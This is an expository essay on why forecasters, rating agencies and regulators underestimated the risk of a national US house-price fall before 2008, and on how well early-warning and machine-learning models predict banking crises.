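Many analysts of mortgage securities thought a national fall in house prices was unlikely. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reviews what analysts at five major banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. In December 2005, analysts at one bank called the risk of a national decline "remote" because house prices had not fallen nationally in any year since at least 1972.

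One bank's claim that American house prices had not fallen since 1972 left out the Depression. Prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and by early 1934 more than 40% of mortgaged homes in American cities were in default. The claim also ignored inflation. Analysts at another bank pointed out in November 2005 that prices had often fallen in real terms.

Anyone searching by region or country would have found more cases of falling property prices. House prices in Houston fell by more than a fifth in the 1980s, during an oil and property bust in which nine of the ten largest banking companies in Texas needed outside help. Prices in Los Angeles fell by more than a quarter between 1990 and 1996. Japanese land prices had been falling since 1991. Finland, Sweden and Norway each had a housing slump and a banking crisis around 1990. British house prices fell by about a fifth between 1989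 and 1993, though no general banking crisis followed.

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2003 found 20 housing busts in 14 rich countries since 1970, in which prices fell by an average of about 30% after inflation. About 40% of housing booms had ended in a bust. Anyone who thought the United States was in a housing boom in 2005 should have started with that base rate as the chance of a bust, though it gave no indication of when one would happen.

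Analysts who thought a national fall in house prices was a remote possibility knew that prices had fallen in some regions before. They noted that each regional fall had come with a deep regional recession, and few economists expected a national recession soon. This was a sensible use of precedent, but it assumed that recessions cause house prices to fall, rather than the reverse. House prices began to fall in 2006, while the economy was still growing.

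Even without an earlier national slump to study, forecasters could have seen why the next slump might not stay regional. Earlier booms often had local causes, such as oil in Texas. By 2005 lenders were making similar loans in Florida, Nevada and California and selling them to the same investors, who could lose confidence in all three states at once.

### Five mortgages and one safe slice

Leaving out a national slump was a particularly costly mistake because of how banks divided mortgage pools. Banks put thousands of loans into a pool and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in slices, called *tranches*. The holders of the lowest slice took the first losses, and the holders of the safest slice lost money only when the others had lost everything.

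Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), illustrates this with a pool of five mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. The safest slice loses money only if all five borrowers default. If they default independently of one another, the probability of this is

$$0.05^5 = \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}.$$

If the five borrowers always default together, the chance that all five default is 5%. The slice is 160,000 times as risky as it would be if they defaulted independently, although the risk of each mortgage is the same.

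Real mortgages are somewhere in between. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump. Each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise, so the overall chance is still 5%. If nothing else links the borrowers, the probability that all five default is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^5 + 0.1 \times 0.32^5 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}000}.$$

For the safest slice, including the slump at all matters far more than getting its probability right. An analyst whose data come only from good years will see a default rate of 2% and no tendency for borrowers to default together. She will estimate the risk to the safest slice at $0.02^5$, or about 1 in 312 million, which is too low by a factor of about 100,000. If she had included the slump but given it half its true probability, her estimate would have been 1 in 6,000, too low by a factor of only two.

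Rating agencies underestimated the risk of *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), securities built from other debts, which in the years before the crisis were often the lower slices of mortgage pools. Silver reports that Standard & Poor's (S&P), a large rating agency, estimated that a CDO with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. By S&P's own later count, about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate.

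### Ratings that depended on tiny errors

Small mistakes about the underlying loans were enough to ruin the ratings of some of these securities. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows why with a pool of two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The upper slice fails only if both bonds default, and the lower slice fails if either does. If all defaults are independent, these chances are 1% and 19%. A bank can then combine the lower slices of two such pools and divide them again. The new upper slice fails only if both lower slices do, which happens 3.6% of the time, so it looks safer than the original bonds.

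Coval and his co-authors then simulated a more realistic version. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. In each pool the bottom slice took the first 6% of losses, the middle slice the next 6% and the top slice the rest. They combined the 40 middle slices into a new pool and divided it the same way. They then changed their assumptions about the bonds and worked out what rating each slice would now deserve. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses that agencies add to ratings.

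| Slice | Original rating | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Default risk 12.5% | Default correlation 40%, not 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, original pool | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A |
| Middle, original pool | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB |
| Top, new pool | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA |
| Middle, new pool | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B |

A rise in default risk from 5% to 7.5% would hardly affect the bonds' ratings, but it would lower the rating of the new pool's middle slice from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that slice would lose half its expected payout. The researchers also assumed that the 40 pools were unrelated, whereas many real mortgage pools contained loans from the same places and years.

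The agencies therefore needed very accurate estimates for a kind of loan that had barely existed before the late 1990s. They were also rating more and more securities built from other securities. Coval and colleagues cite figures from the rating agency Moody's showing that the share of CDOs backed by other structured products rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. In 2007 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold 30 AAA slices of CDOs built from asset-backed securities, and 27 of them soon had junk ratings.

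Even an accurate credit rating would not have shown whether a security was likely to default in good economic times or bad. An insurer's catastrophe bond, which stops paying if a hurricane strikes, might have the same chance of default as the top slice of a mortgage pool. But a hurricane can strike whatever the state of the economy, while the top slice defaults only when a great many borrowers are in trouble at once. Investors in the top slice lose money when their other investments are also doing badly, so they should have demanded a higher return than on the catastrophe bond.

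### Lenders who stopped asking questions

Data on earlier loans became a worse guide to new ones as lenders sold more of their loans. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and then sold to investors. Investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation. Uday Rajan gives examples in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, such as whether the borrower's job is secure and whether large bills are coming.

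Half the applicants with a given credit score might have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 16% chance. A lender that keeps its loans will ask about jobs and turn away the second group, so its borrowers with this score will default 4% of the time. A lender that plans to sell its loans gains little by asking, so it accepts everyone, and the default rate rises to 10%. The credit scores haven't changed, so a model fitted on the earlier loans will still predict 4%.

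Rajan and colleagues found that lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors, and that the rate on a loan became a worse guide to whether the borrower would default. A model fitted when lenders sold few of their loans later predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers whom it would have been most useful to talk to. The three economists call this an example of the *Lucas critique*, Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that relationships measured under one set of rules can break down when the rules change, because people change their behaviour.

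Gerardi's team found that loans had become riskier, mainly because borrowers owed more relative to the value of their homes, and that investors couldn't see the full increase in risk. It is unclear how much of the disaster this explains. The added risk that the researchers could measure was far too small to account for the defaults, and the average loan from 2006 did worse than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. Their models also predicted too few foreclosures. They say that lending standards might have declined in ways the data didn't show, or that they might have used the wrong formula for the effect of falling house prices. Nobody had managed to separate the two explanations, they say.

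### Right about the losses, wrong about the odds

Gerardi and colleagues wanted to know which part of the forecast went wrong. They divided the growth of foreclosures $f$ over time into two parts:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}.$$

To forecast foreclosures, an analyst had to estimate how strongly they respond to house prices and how those prices would change over time. The analyst could have gone wrong by underestimating either the effect of a fall in prices on foreclosures or the fall itself.

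"Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis" tests whether an analyst at the start of 2005 could have predicted the foreclosures that followed, given the later path of house prices. The paper fits a model to Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, when prices were rising, and then gives it the prices that followed. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who had bought in 2004, and for 63% among those who had bought in 2005.

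A model fitted to a period of rising house prices can forecast defaults when prices fall, because even in good years some owners have much less equity (the part of the house's value that they don't owe) than others. Those with little equity default more often, and the model extends this pattern to owners who owe more than their house is worth. This works only if the analyst chooses a suitable curve, and a straight line would have failed. Recent data on the right kind of borrower was more useful here than an actual precedent. The forecasts got worse when the researchers added the years from 1990, even though those years included a fall in prices. With the longer record, the model accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers, mainly because it gave a lower estimate of the extra risk from subprime borrowers.

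Analysts could also compare cities. In April 2006 one bank's report showed that in Bakersfield, California, where house prices had risen 88% since borrowers took out their loans, 2% of subprime loans were behind on payments. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen only 6%, 20% were behind. If the analysts had extended their curve relating price changes to late payments to a 20% fall in prices, they would have forecast that 35% of loans would be behind. The actual figure in May 2008 was 39%.

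In August 2005, three years before the bank failed, Lehman Brothers analysts published a forecast with five possible paths for house prices. They gave each path a probability and calculated the resulting losses on a typical pool of subprime loans.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Losses on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% | 1–6% |
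| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell slightly faster over the next three years than in the meltdown scenario. By autumn 2008, market prices implied losses of between 17% and 22% on similar mortgage pools. The Lehman analysts had forecast very well the losses that such a fall in house prices would cause, but they had given the scenario a probability of 5%.

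The low probability assigned to a meltdown made the pool as a whole look acceptable. If losses in the three better scenarios are 1%, 3% and 6%, the average loss across all five is about 6%. If the probability of a meltdown rises from 5% to 40%, in line with the IMF's base rate for housing booms, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the average loss is about 10%. A slice that would fail only in a meltdown becomes eight times as likely to suffer a loss.

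Even a 5% chance of a meltdown was too high for the ratings that mortgage securities had received. Lehman's tables implied that a meltdown would cause many highly rated securities to default, so by Lehman's own numbers each of these had at least a 5% chance of default. The rating agency Fitch's historical figures, which Coval and his co-authors reproduce, show that bonds with that much risk over ten years belong near the bottom of the BBB range, while AAA bonds default 0.19% of the time. Lehman's analysts had published both numbers needed to see this, but they did not discuss what a meltdown would do.

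People generally understood the damage that falling house prices would cause, but S&P was the main exception. In September 2005 it tested a fall in prices of 30% for half of a mortgage pool and 10% for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade securities (those rated BBB or above). Analysts at one bank objected that S&P's loss figure was less than half of theirs for the same scenario. Only 0.07% of the AAA mortgage securities S&P had rated between 1978 and 2004 had defaulted, but this record offered little reassurance because house prices had not fallen nationally in that period.

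In *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, the economist Bryan Caplan is baffled that experts worked out how mortgages would respond to house prices, which he considers the hard problem, but failed at the easier one of judging whether prices could keep soaring. He cites Robert Shiller's calculation that real house prices rose by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's analysts nevertheless thought a sustained rise of 8 or 11% a year was six times as likely as a meltdown. People who dismissed the possibility of a national fall in prices because it had never happened were accepting a boom that also had little precedent.

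Predicting whether house prices would fall was harder than Caplan suggests. Gerardi and colleagues describe a debate in which some competent economists thought that prices were reasonable, and they conclude that a person could honestly believe in early 2005 that prices wouldn't fall much. That is a good defence of someone who thought a large fall less likely than not, but a poor defence of someone who gave it a 5% probability, because the experts disagreed so much.

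The optimism also continued after the evidence stopped supporting it. One bank's monthly updates on house prices reported signs of "stabilization" each month from December 2006 through March 2007. The September 2007 headline was "Near the bottom", and the November headline began with "UGLY!"

### What insiders did with their own money

These analysts worked for banks that profited from selling mortgage securities, so they might not have believed what they wrote. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked for evidence of private beliefs in the home purchases of about 400 managers who worked in securitisation. They compared these purchases with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who didn't cover housing.

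During the boom, managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and their own property investments did worse. If they had secretly expected a crash, they should have sold their houses, or at least put off buying more.

This is strong evidence against the idea that these managers knew a crash was coming and sold bad securities to people who didn't, but it doesn't show that they were careful. A manager can sincerely believe that house prices will rise because his bonus gives him no reason to check. He might also know that some of his loans are bad without expecting house prices to fall nationally.

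Bank shareholders seem to have been just as mistaken, and not only in 2008. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied 20 rich countries between 1920 and 2012. They counted a crash whenever an index of bank shares fell by more than 30% in a quarter. The chance of a crash within three years was normally about 19%. It rose by 5.4 percentage points when bank lending had grown one standard deviation faster than usual.

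The same increase in lending reduced the average return on bank shares over the next three years by 11.4 percentage points. After the very largest booms, shareholders took more risk and lost money on average, with bank shares returning 37.3% less over three years than a safe short-term investment. Shareholders who noticed the danger of a crash would have paid less for the shares, and the lower price would have given them a higher average return to make up for the risk.

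This result is stronger evidence against Fama's view than the industry run-ups described above, after which the average return was about the same as the market's. The size of the loss is uncertain, however, because the standard error implies a range from about 8% to 66% and the large booms come from only 19 separate episodes. Baron and Xiong took care to use only information available at the time, and the pattern also holds between 1950 and 2003. An investor with the right data could therefore have found the pattern before the American boom ended.

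The finding also weakens a popular account in which bankers gambled against the wishes of their shareholders. If shareholders didn't see the danger, giving them more control over banks would not have helped much. Regulators would not have learned much from share prices either. Baron and Xiong point out that the market price of insurance against American banks defaulting also gave little warning in 2006 and early 2007.

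### From mortgage losses to a panic

Knowing the losses on mortgages was still not enough to foresee the crisis. In February 2008, *Leveraged Losses* (Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues, 2008) estimated the eventual losses at about \$400 billion, but stressed that this was very uncertain. That was less than 3% of annual American output. Shareholders had lost several times as much in the dot-com crash without a banking crisis.

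The difference was that institutions with a lot of debt now bore many of the losses. Greenlaw and colleagues expected such institutions in the United States to take about half of the total. If lenders keep their assets at ten times their capital and lose \$200 billion, they have to cut their assets by \$2 trillion unless they raise new capital. Economists could work this out six months before Lehman failed, but this calculation would have been much more useful a few years earlier.

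Officials had been far less worried. According to Noahpinion, records of the Federal Reserve's meetings in 2007 show that Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who later succeeded him, expected a soft landing. But Bernanke was too generous in saying that nobody had anticipated a run on the system.

At a conference in August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He argued that fund managers had a reason to take hidden risks that rarely go wrong. A manager who earns an extra 1% a year by insuring others against a disaster that happens once in 20 years will look skilful and collect a bonus in 19 of those years. Rajan also noticed that banks often kept the riskiest slices of what they sold to investors, although many people assumed they had passed on all their risks. He warned that if banks came to doubt one another's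 soundness, they might stop lending to each other, and "one could well have a full-blown financial crisis".

Rajan had identified a weakness and made a conditional forecast, without giving a date or a probability. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided". In autumn 2005 analysts at one of the banks in Gerardi's study wrote that a downgrade of highly rated mortgage securities could by itself be "disastrous" for investors who had to value them at market prices, even if borrowers' defaults never caused losses on those securities. This is roughly what happened in the summer of 2007. The analysts made the point briefly and remained optimistic about subprime lending.

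From about 2002, Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, argued that fast growth in credit and asset prices could end in a crisis even when inflation was low, so central banks shouldn't treat low inflation as a sign of safety. In its annual report of June 2007, the BIS noted that virtually nobody had foreseen the Depression or Japan's crisis, and that both had followed years of strong growth without inflation. The BIS understood the danger better than most central banks did, but a central banker who began preparing for a crisis in 2003 would have waited several years for it.

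### A list of people who were right

In a 2009 paper, the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer looked for people who had predicted the crisis, in response to the claim that nobody had seen it coming. He counted only public forecasts that linked a fall in property prices to a recession, explained the reasoning and gave some indication of timing. He found twelve forecasters who met these criteria, including Wynne Godley, Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Steve Keen.

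Bezemer thought that most of the people who had warned of the crisis shared a method. They tracked how much households and firms owed, and to whom, and asked whether incomes could support the debt. Standard forecasting models at the time mostly left out banks and debt, so they could hardly have forecast a banking crisis.

The list proves that some people gave reasoned warnings, but not that their method works, because Bezemer chose people who had been right about one event. To test the method, he would also have needed to include the forecasters who used it and missed the crisis, and the crises his twelve predicted that never came. Roubini had expected the trouble to start with a flight from the dollar. Keen later forecast a large fall in Australian house prices and lost a bet about it. According to Noahpinion, forecasters outside the mainstream have repeatedly predicted new crises since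 2008 and been wrong.

Making a fortune from the crash is weak evidence of general forecasting skill. The hedge-fund manager John Paulson made about \$15 billion by buying insurance against mortgage defaults. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Greatest Trade Ever* (2009), he relied on a calculation by his colleague Paolo Pellegrini. House prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000 and by more than 7% a year since then, so they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend. Paulson's success still shows that public data and a trend line were enough to make a crash look plausible.

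### What the IMF already had

The IMF is a more informative case, because it had a duty to warn its member countries and was not chosen in hindsight for having been right. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings. In April 2007 the IMF was still telling its members that risks to the world economy seemed "less threatening than six months ago". It had praised American and British finance as innovative and had been positive about Iceland, whose banks' assets had grown to almost ten times the country's GDP.

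The evaluators found that IMF staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth, household debt and risky financial products. They did not consider missing data the main problem. Many staff assumed that a crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. Departments didn't share what they knew, and some economists thought that contradicting the authorities of powerful countries would damage their careers. In its surveillance of the United States, the IMF made little use of Rajan's warnings, even though he was its chief economist. The IMF had also published the 40% base rate for housing busts three years before American house prices peaked.

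### Data, probabilities and incentives

Missing data explain rather little of the failure to foresee losses on ordinary mortgage securities. Models built on data with no fall in house prices could still predict most of the foreclosures when given the correct prices, and Massachusetts had records of an earlier fall. Better data might have helped more with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose safety depended on how often mortgage pools failed together. But rating agencies could have refused to rate CDOs AAA, and the lack of evidence was a good reason to do so.

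Most of the error was in estimating the probability of a national fall in house prices. Lehman's analysts predicted its effects almost exactly but were far too confident that it wouldn't happen. Foreign and regional cases suggested a much higher probability. If investors had assumed a probability of even 20%, they would have demanded more protection or a higher return, and lenders would have had less money to lend.

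Incentives help explain why so many people kept such a low figure. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, and the banks that sold them paid for the ratings. In a 2012 study of 916 CDOs, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that a leading agency often gave AAA ratings to larger slices than its own main model supported. They estimate that these AAA slices had, on average, only enough protection for a BBB rating. The model already had no past national slump to draw on, so that gap can't explain why the agency was more generous than its model.

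Calomiris (2008) puts more of the blame on the buyers. He argues that investments in subprime securities were unwise given the information available at the time, and that the best explanation for them is a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients. Managers earned fees for investing the money and didn't bear most of the losses. The home purchases that Cheng and his co-authors studied are evidence against the idea that managers knew the investments were unwise, but they fit quite well with a weaker version of the argument, in which managers believed what was convenient for them and had no reason to look for evidence that might change their minds.

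Widespread optimism doesn't excuse the regulators. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that households were staking several times their wealth on a market they had little chance of understanding, and that regulating mortgages was the regulators' job, whatever mistakes other investors made. Regulators could have seen this without predicting a crash. Lehman was one of the most optimistic firms in the market, and even the 5% chance it gave a crash was high enough to justify asking which banks would survive one.

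## Whether warning models catch crises unlike those they were built on

Lehman's analysts used judgement when they gave a housing meltdown a 5% chance. An early-warning model calculates the probability from a formula fitted to past crises. Pay incentives don't affect the formula, but an economist still chooses which crises and indicators go into it. If the next crisis is unlike those crises, the formula may be no more accurate than the analysts' guess.

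Out-of-sample tests check a model on events that its builders didn't use. In these tests, the best of three models proposed before the Asian crisis of 1997 was only slightly better than guessing, and two later models missed the American crisis of 2007 completely. Newer models look much better, but their builders already knew what had happened in 2008.

### From past crises to an alarm

A model builder starts with a list of crises and marks the period before each one, usually one to three years, as "pre-crisis". She then looks for indicators that differed between those periods and quiet ones.

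In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart developed a simple warning model called the *signals approach*. Each indicator has a threshold set at a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator gives a signal whenever credit growth is in the top fifth of that country's observations. Kaminsky later combined the signals into an index and counted how often a crisis had followed each of its values.

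A lower threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms. The *hit rate* is the share of pre-crisis periods in which the model gives an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of quiet periods in which it does. The table shows how both rates might change with the threshold for a hypothetical model if 4% of years come just before a crisis.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 years | Share of alarms that are right |
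|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 40% | 5% | 64 | 25% |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 120 | 20% |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 224 | 14% |
| Loose | 95% | 50% | 518 | 7% |

Kaminsky and her co-authors chose the threshold with the lowest ratio of false-alarm rate to hit rate. This rule is questionable because it puts little weight on missed crises. It ranks a model that catches 10% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 1% (a ratio of 0.1) above one that catches 80% with a rate of 20% (a ratio of 0.25), though few governments would prefer the first model.

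Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the share of crisis-quiet pairs of years in which the model assigns the crisis year the higher risk. Schularick and Taylor's credit model had an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The hypothetical model in the table would have one of about 0.86.

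### Why most alarms are false

Even that model's alarms are usually false because, as in the earlier example of property booms, quiet years far outnumber those before a crisis. At the moderate threshold, the model gives 32 correct alarms and 192 false ones in 1,000 years.

An alarm still raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to 14%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1%, since a crisis followed only 8 of the 776 years with no alarm.

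The share of correct alarms also depends on how soon a crisis must follow. If an alarm counts as correct when a crisis starts within three years, about 12% of years are pre-crisis years. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, 35% of alarms are then correct, although the model is no better at telling dangerous years from quiet ones. The business red zone of Greenwood and colleagues has a strict threshold by this standard. It raises alarms in only 34 of 151 pre-crisis observations and only 41 of 1,107 quiet ones.

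### Models built before the Asian crisis

In July 1997 Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate, and the crisis soon spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how well someone in late 1996 could have predicted the crisis with three models proposed before 1997. The models forecast currency crises, which are large falls in a currency's value or in a central bank's reserves, but the Asian crisis was also a banking crisis.

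Berg and Pattillo fitted the signals model on data from 23 countries up to April 1995 and then tested it on 460 later monthly observations, of which 122 came within two years before a crisis. When an alarm meant an estimated probability of a crisis above 25%, the model gave 83 alarms and caught 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months. A crisis came within two years after 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of those without one. With the cut-off at 50%, the model caught only 5 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

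These forecasts were better than guesses, but they would have drawn attention to the wrong countries. Throughout 1996 the estimated probability of a crisis stayed below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia and was above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which weren't yet in crisis by the model's definition. Across all 23 countries, the forecasts explained 28% of the variation in how badly countries ranked in 1997.

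Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco built a model to explain why Mexico's crisis of December 1994 hurt some countries more than others. It explained 69% of the variation in 1995, but it had seven coefficients for only 20 countries, so it could fit accidents of that episode. No version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained more than 5% of the variation in 1997. A model by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, fitted on annual data from developing countries, explained 11%, which could easily be chance.

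Tornell later changed the model slightly and found that the new version, fitted only on the Mexican episode, predicted 1997 well. Berg and Pattillo rightly don't accept this as a successful forecast, because Tornell chose the changes after seeing what happened in 1997. An economist who tries enough versions will probably find one that "predicts" a known crisis, even if the fitting uses only earlier data. An out-of-sample test is much more convincing if the economist also settled on the model before the event.

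None of the three models included the ratio of a country's short-term foreign debt to its reserves. Many economists now think this ratio was among the most important indicators in 1997, because it shows whether a country could pay if its foreign lenders all refused to renew their loans at once. Someone who reasoned from the causes of bank runs could have thought of it before the crisis.

### Two attempts to explain 2008

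In *Could Early Warning Systems Have Helped to Predict the Sub Prime Crisis?*, Davis and Karim fitted two models to data from 105 countries for 1979 to 1999. They then calculated the probability of an American banking crisis in each year from 2000 to 2007.

One model, a logit regression like the one Schularick and Taylor used, put the probability at 1.9% in 2001, 1.3% in 2006 and 1.0% in 2007, so its lowest estimate was for the year the crisis began. The other, a *decision tree*, which sorts countries with a series of yes-or-no questions, put it at 0.6% in every year.

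The tree's prediction for the United States never changed because the country met none of the conditions the tree tested: credit shrinking by more than 4%, interest rates after inflation above 14%, and a currency that had lost more than 39% of its value. These are good signs of trouble in a developing country in the 1980s. Of the 72 crises in the full data set, 65 were in emerging markets. In the logit, fast credit growth made almost no difference to the estimated probability.

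The tree still classified 87.5% of the years correctly, because the United States had no crisis in seven of the eight. Never predicting a crisis would give the same score, so researchers shouldn't judge these models by this common measure.

Davis and Karim thought that a model for rich countries might do better. In June 2009, Barrell, Davis and colleagues pointed out in *Bank Regulation, Property Prices and Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises* that earlier models generally left out bank capital, bank liquidity and property prices. They built a model for rich countries that included all three. The correction was sensible, but it came after a crisis that had made the importance of these factors obvious.

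In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried to explain why the crisis hurt some of 107 countries more than others. This should have been easier than predicting the crisis, since they took it as given that one happened in 2008. They measured severity by combining changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then tested more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including credit growth, house prices, bank regulation and foreign borrowing.

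Only one of them, the rise in share prices before the crisis, was reliably related to severity. The two economists tried other measures and groups of countries in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011) and again found few clear indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed to have suffered smaller slowdowns. They had expected better results because, unlike a real forecaster, they knew which countries had suffered.

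Rose and Spiegel's result is a serious problem for ranking countries by danger, but less of one for judging whether danger is rising in general. They ignored links between countries, and they acknowledge that the crisis may have spread from the United States for reasons unrelated to conditions elsewhere. German banks, for example, lost money on American mortgage securities although Germany had had no housing boom. That exposure would appear in a list of the banks' assets but not in a list of German indicators.

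### Letting several models compete

The most favourable results come from *machine learning*, a group of methods that search data for patterns with fewer assumptions about their form. In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021) combined the forecasts of 26 models and kept changing how much weight each one got. The title refers to Queen Elizabeth II, who asked in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis coming.

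In the simplest version of their method, the weight on model $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta L_k}},$$

where $L_j$ is the model's total past error and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights respond. With two models, errors of 1 and 3 and $\eta = 1$, the better model gets 88% of the weight. The researchers wanted to recognise the three years before a crisis, so they could only score a forecast three years later, when they knew whether a crisis had followed.

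They had useful results for four countries that had already had a crisis for the method to learn from.

| Country | Earlier crisis | Crisis to predict | AUROC, changing weights | AUROC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1991–95 | 2008–09 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 1991–94 | 2007–10 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Germany | 2001–03 | 2007–13 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Italy | 1991–97 | 2011–13 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

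In France the estimated probability rose steeply at the start of 2005, three years before the crisis, mainly because of a model based on housing and credit. The British warning came mostly from long-term interest rates and house prices relative to rents.

An AUROC of 0.98 is nearly perfect, but each country had only one crisis in the test period. The figure for France shows that most quarters between 2005 and early 2008 got higher scores than the other quarters between 2002 and 2019. Those pre-crisis quarters are consecutive, so they count as one success rather than a dozen. The result also depended on how the researchers combined the models. The worst of the four methods they tried had an AUROC of 0.70 for France.

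They argue that anyone who had read Kindleberger or Minsky would have chosen similar indicators long before 2008. That only partly answers the objection that they relied on hindsight, because they had 244 variables, including different versions of the same series, and some of their models come from post-crisis research.

The abstract of a later version of *Answering the Queen*, which has Vania Stavrakeva as a fourth author, says that the method is guaranteed to outperform any single model "asymptotically", meaning in the long run. A formula in the 2021 version shows how long that run is. With $N$ models and $T$ quarters, and the best choice of $\eta$, the method's total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed combination by at most

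$$\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

For 26 models and the 71 quarters of the French test, the guaranteed bound is about 21.5, or 0.30 per quarter. Forecasting a 50% chance of a crisis every quarter would give a squared error of only 0.25. The guarantee is therefore useless over such a short period, even before allowing for the three-year delay. The case for the method rests on its results in four countries.

### Whether machine learning beats simpler models

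Kristina Bluwstein and five co-authors used a much longer record in a Bank of England working paper. According to Macro Hive's *Can Machine Learning Help Predict Crises*, the data contain 2,499 observations from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. They left out 1930 to 1945, which covers most of the Great Depression. They found that most machine-learning methods predicted crises better than a logit did. The most useful indicators were credit growth and the *yield curve*, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A small or negative gap was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast.

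Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz reached the opposite conclusion in *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (2019). Using about 45 years of data from rich countries, they repeatedly fitted each model to the data up to a certain date, then forecast what came next. The machine-learning methods fitted past crises extremely well, but the logit made better forecasts. It would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many of the countries.

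The length of the record probably explains much of this disagreement. A flexible method can detect that low interest rates are dangerous only in combination with fast credit growth, but it needs many crises to distinguish such a pattern from a coincidence. The testing method may also matter. Bluwstein's team relied heavily on *cross-validation*, in which researchers set aside some of the crises, fit the model on the rest and then test it on the ones they set aside. A model tested on a crisis of 1890 may therefore have been fitted to data from 2008. This is a fair test of whether crises resemble each other, but a forecaster in 1889 would not have had the later data. Bluwstein and her co-authors report that machine learning also did better when they forecast from earlier data alone.

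### What a good score on 2008 is worth

All these tests depend heavily on 2008. Suppose a model gave an alarm in every rich country in 2006 because credit was growing fast around the world. In a data set where 11 of 18 countries entered a crisis in 2008, it would get credit for 11 correct forecasts, although all 11 came from the same global signal. Rose and Spiegel would have found the same model useless, because it gives every country the same score. A model can therefore be good at identifying dangerous years without being able to tell which countries are in danger, and a test that mixes the two will mostly reward it for the years.

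Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so a researcher today may have better data on 2006 than anyone had in 2006. When Fouliard and colleagues repeated their French test with the figures available at the time, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and false alarms appeared around 2014 and 2018. They think the results worsened mostly because they had to leave out the indicators that had worked best, since they couldn't get old versions of the credit and housing data. A forecaster in 2006 did have credit and housing figures, so the real-time test may understate how well the model would have performed, while the original test overstates it.

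A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which events are listed as crises. The French model also gave a warning before the euro crisis of 2011–13, but the official European list doesn't count that as a systemic crisis for France, so the researchers had to score the warning as a false alarm. A French bank supervisor might still have found it useful.

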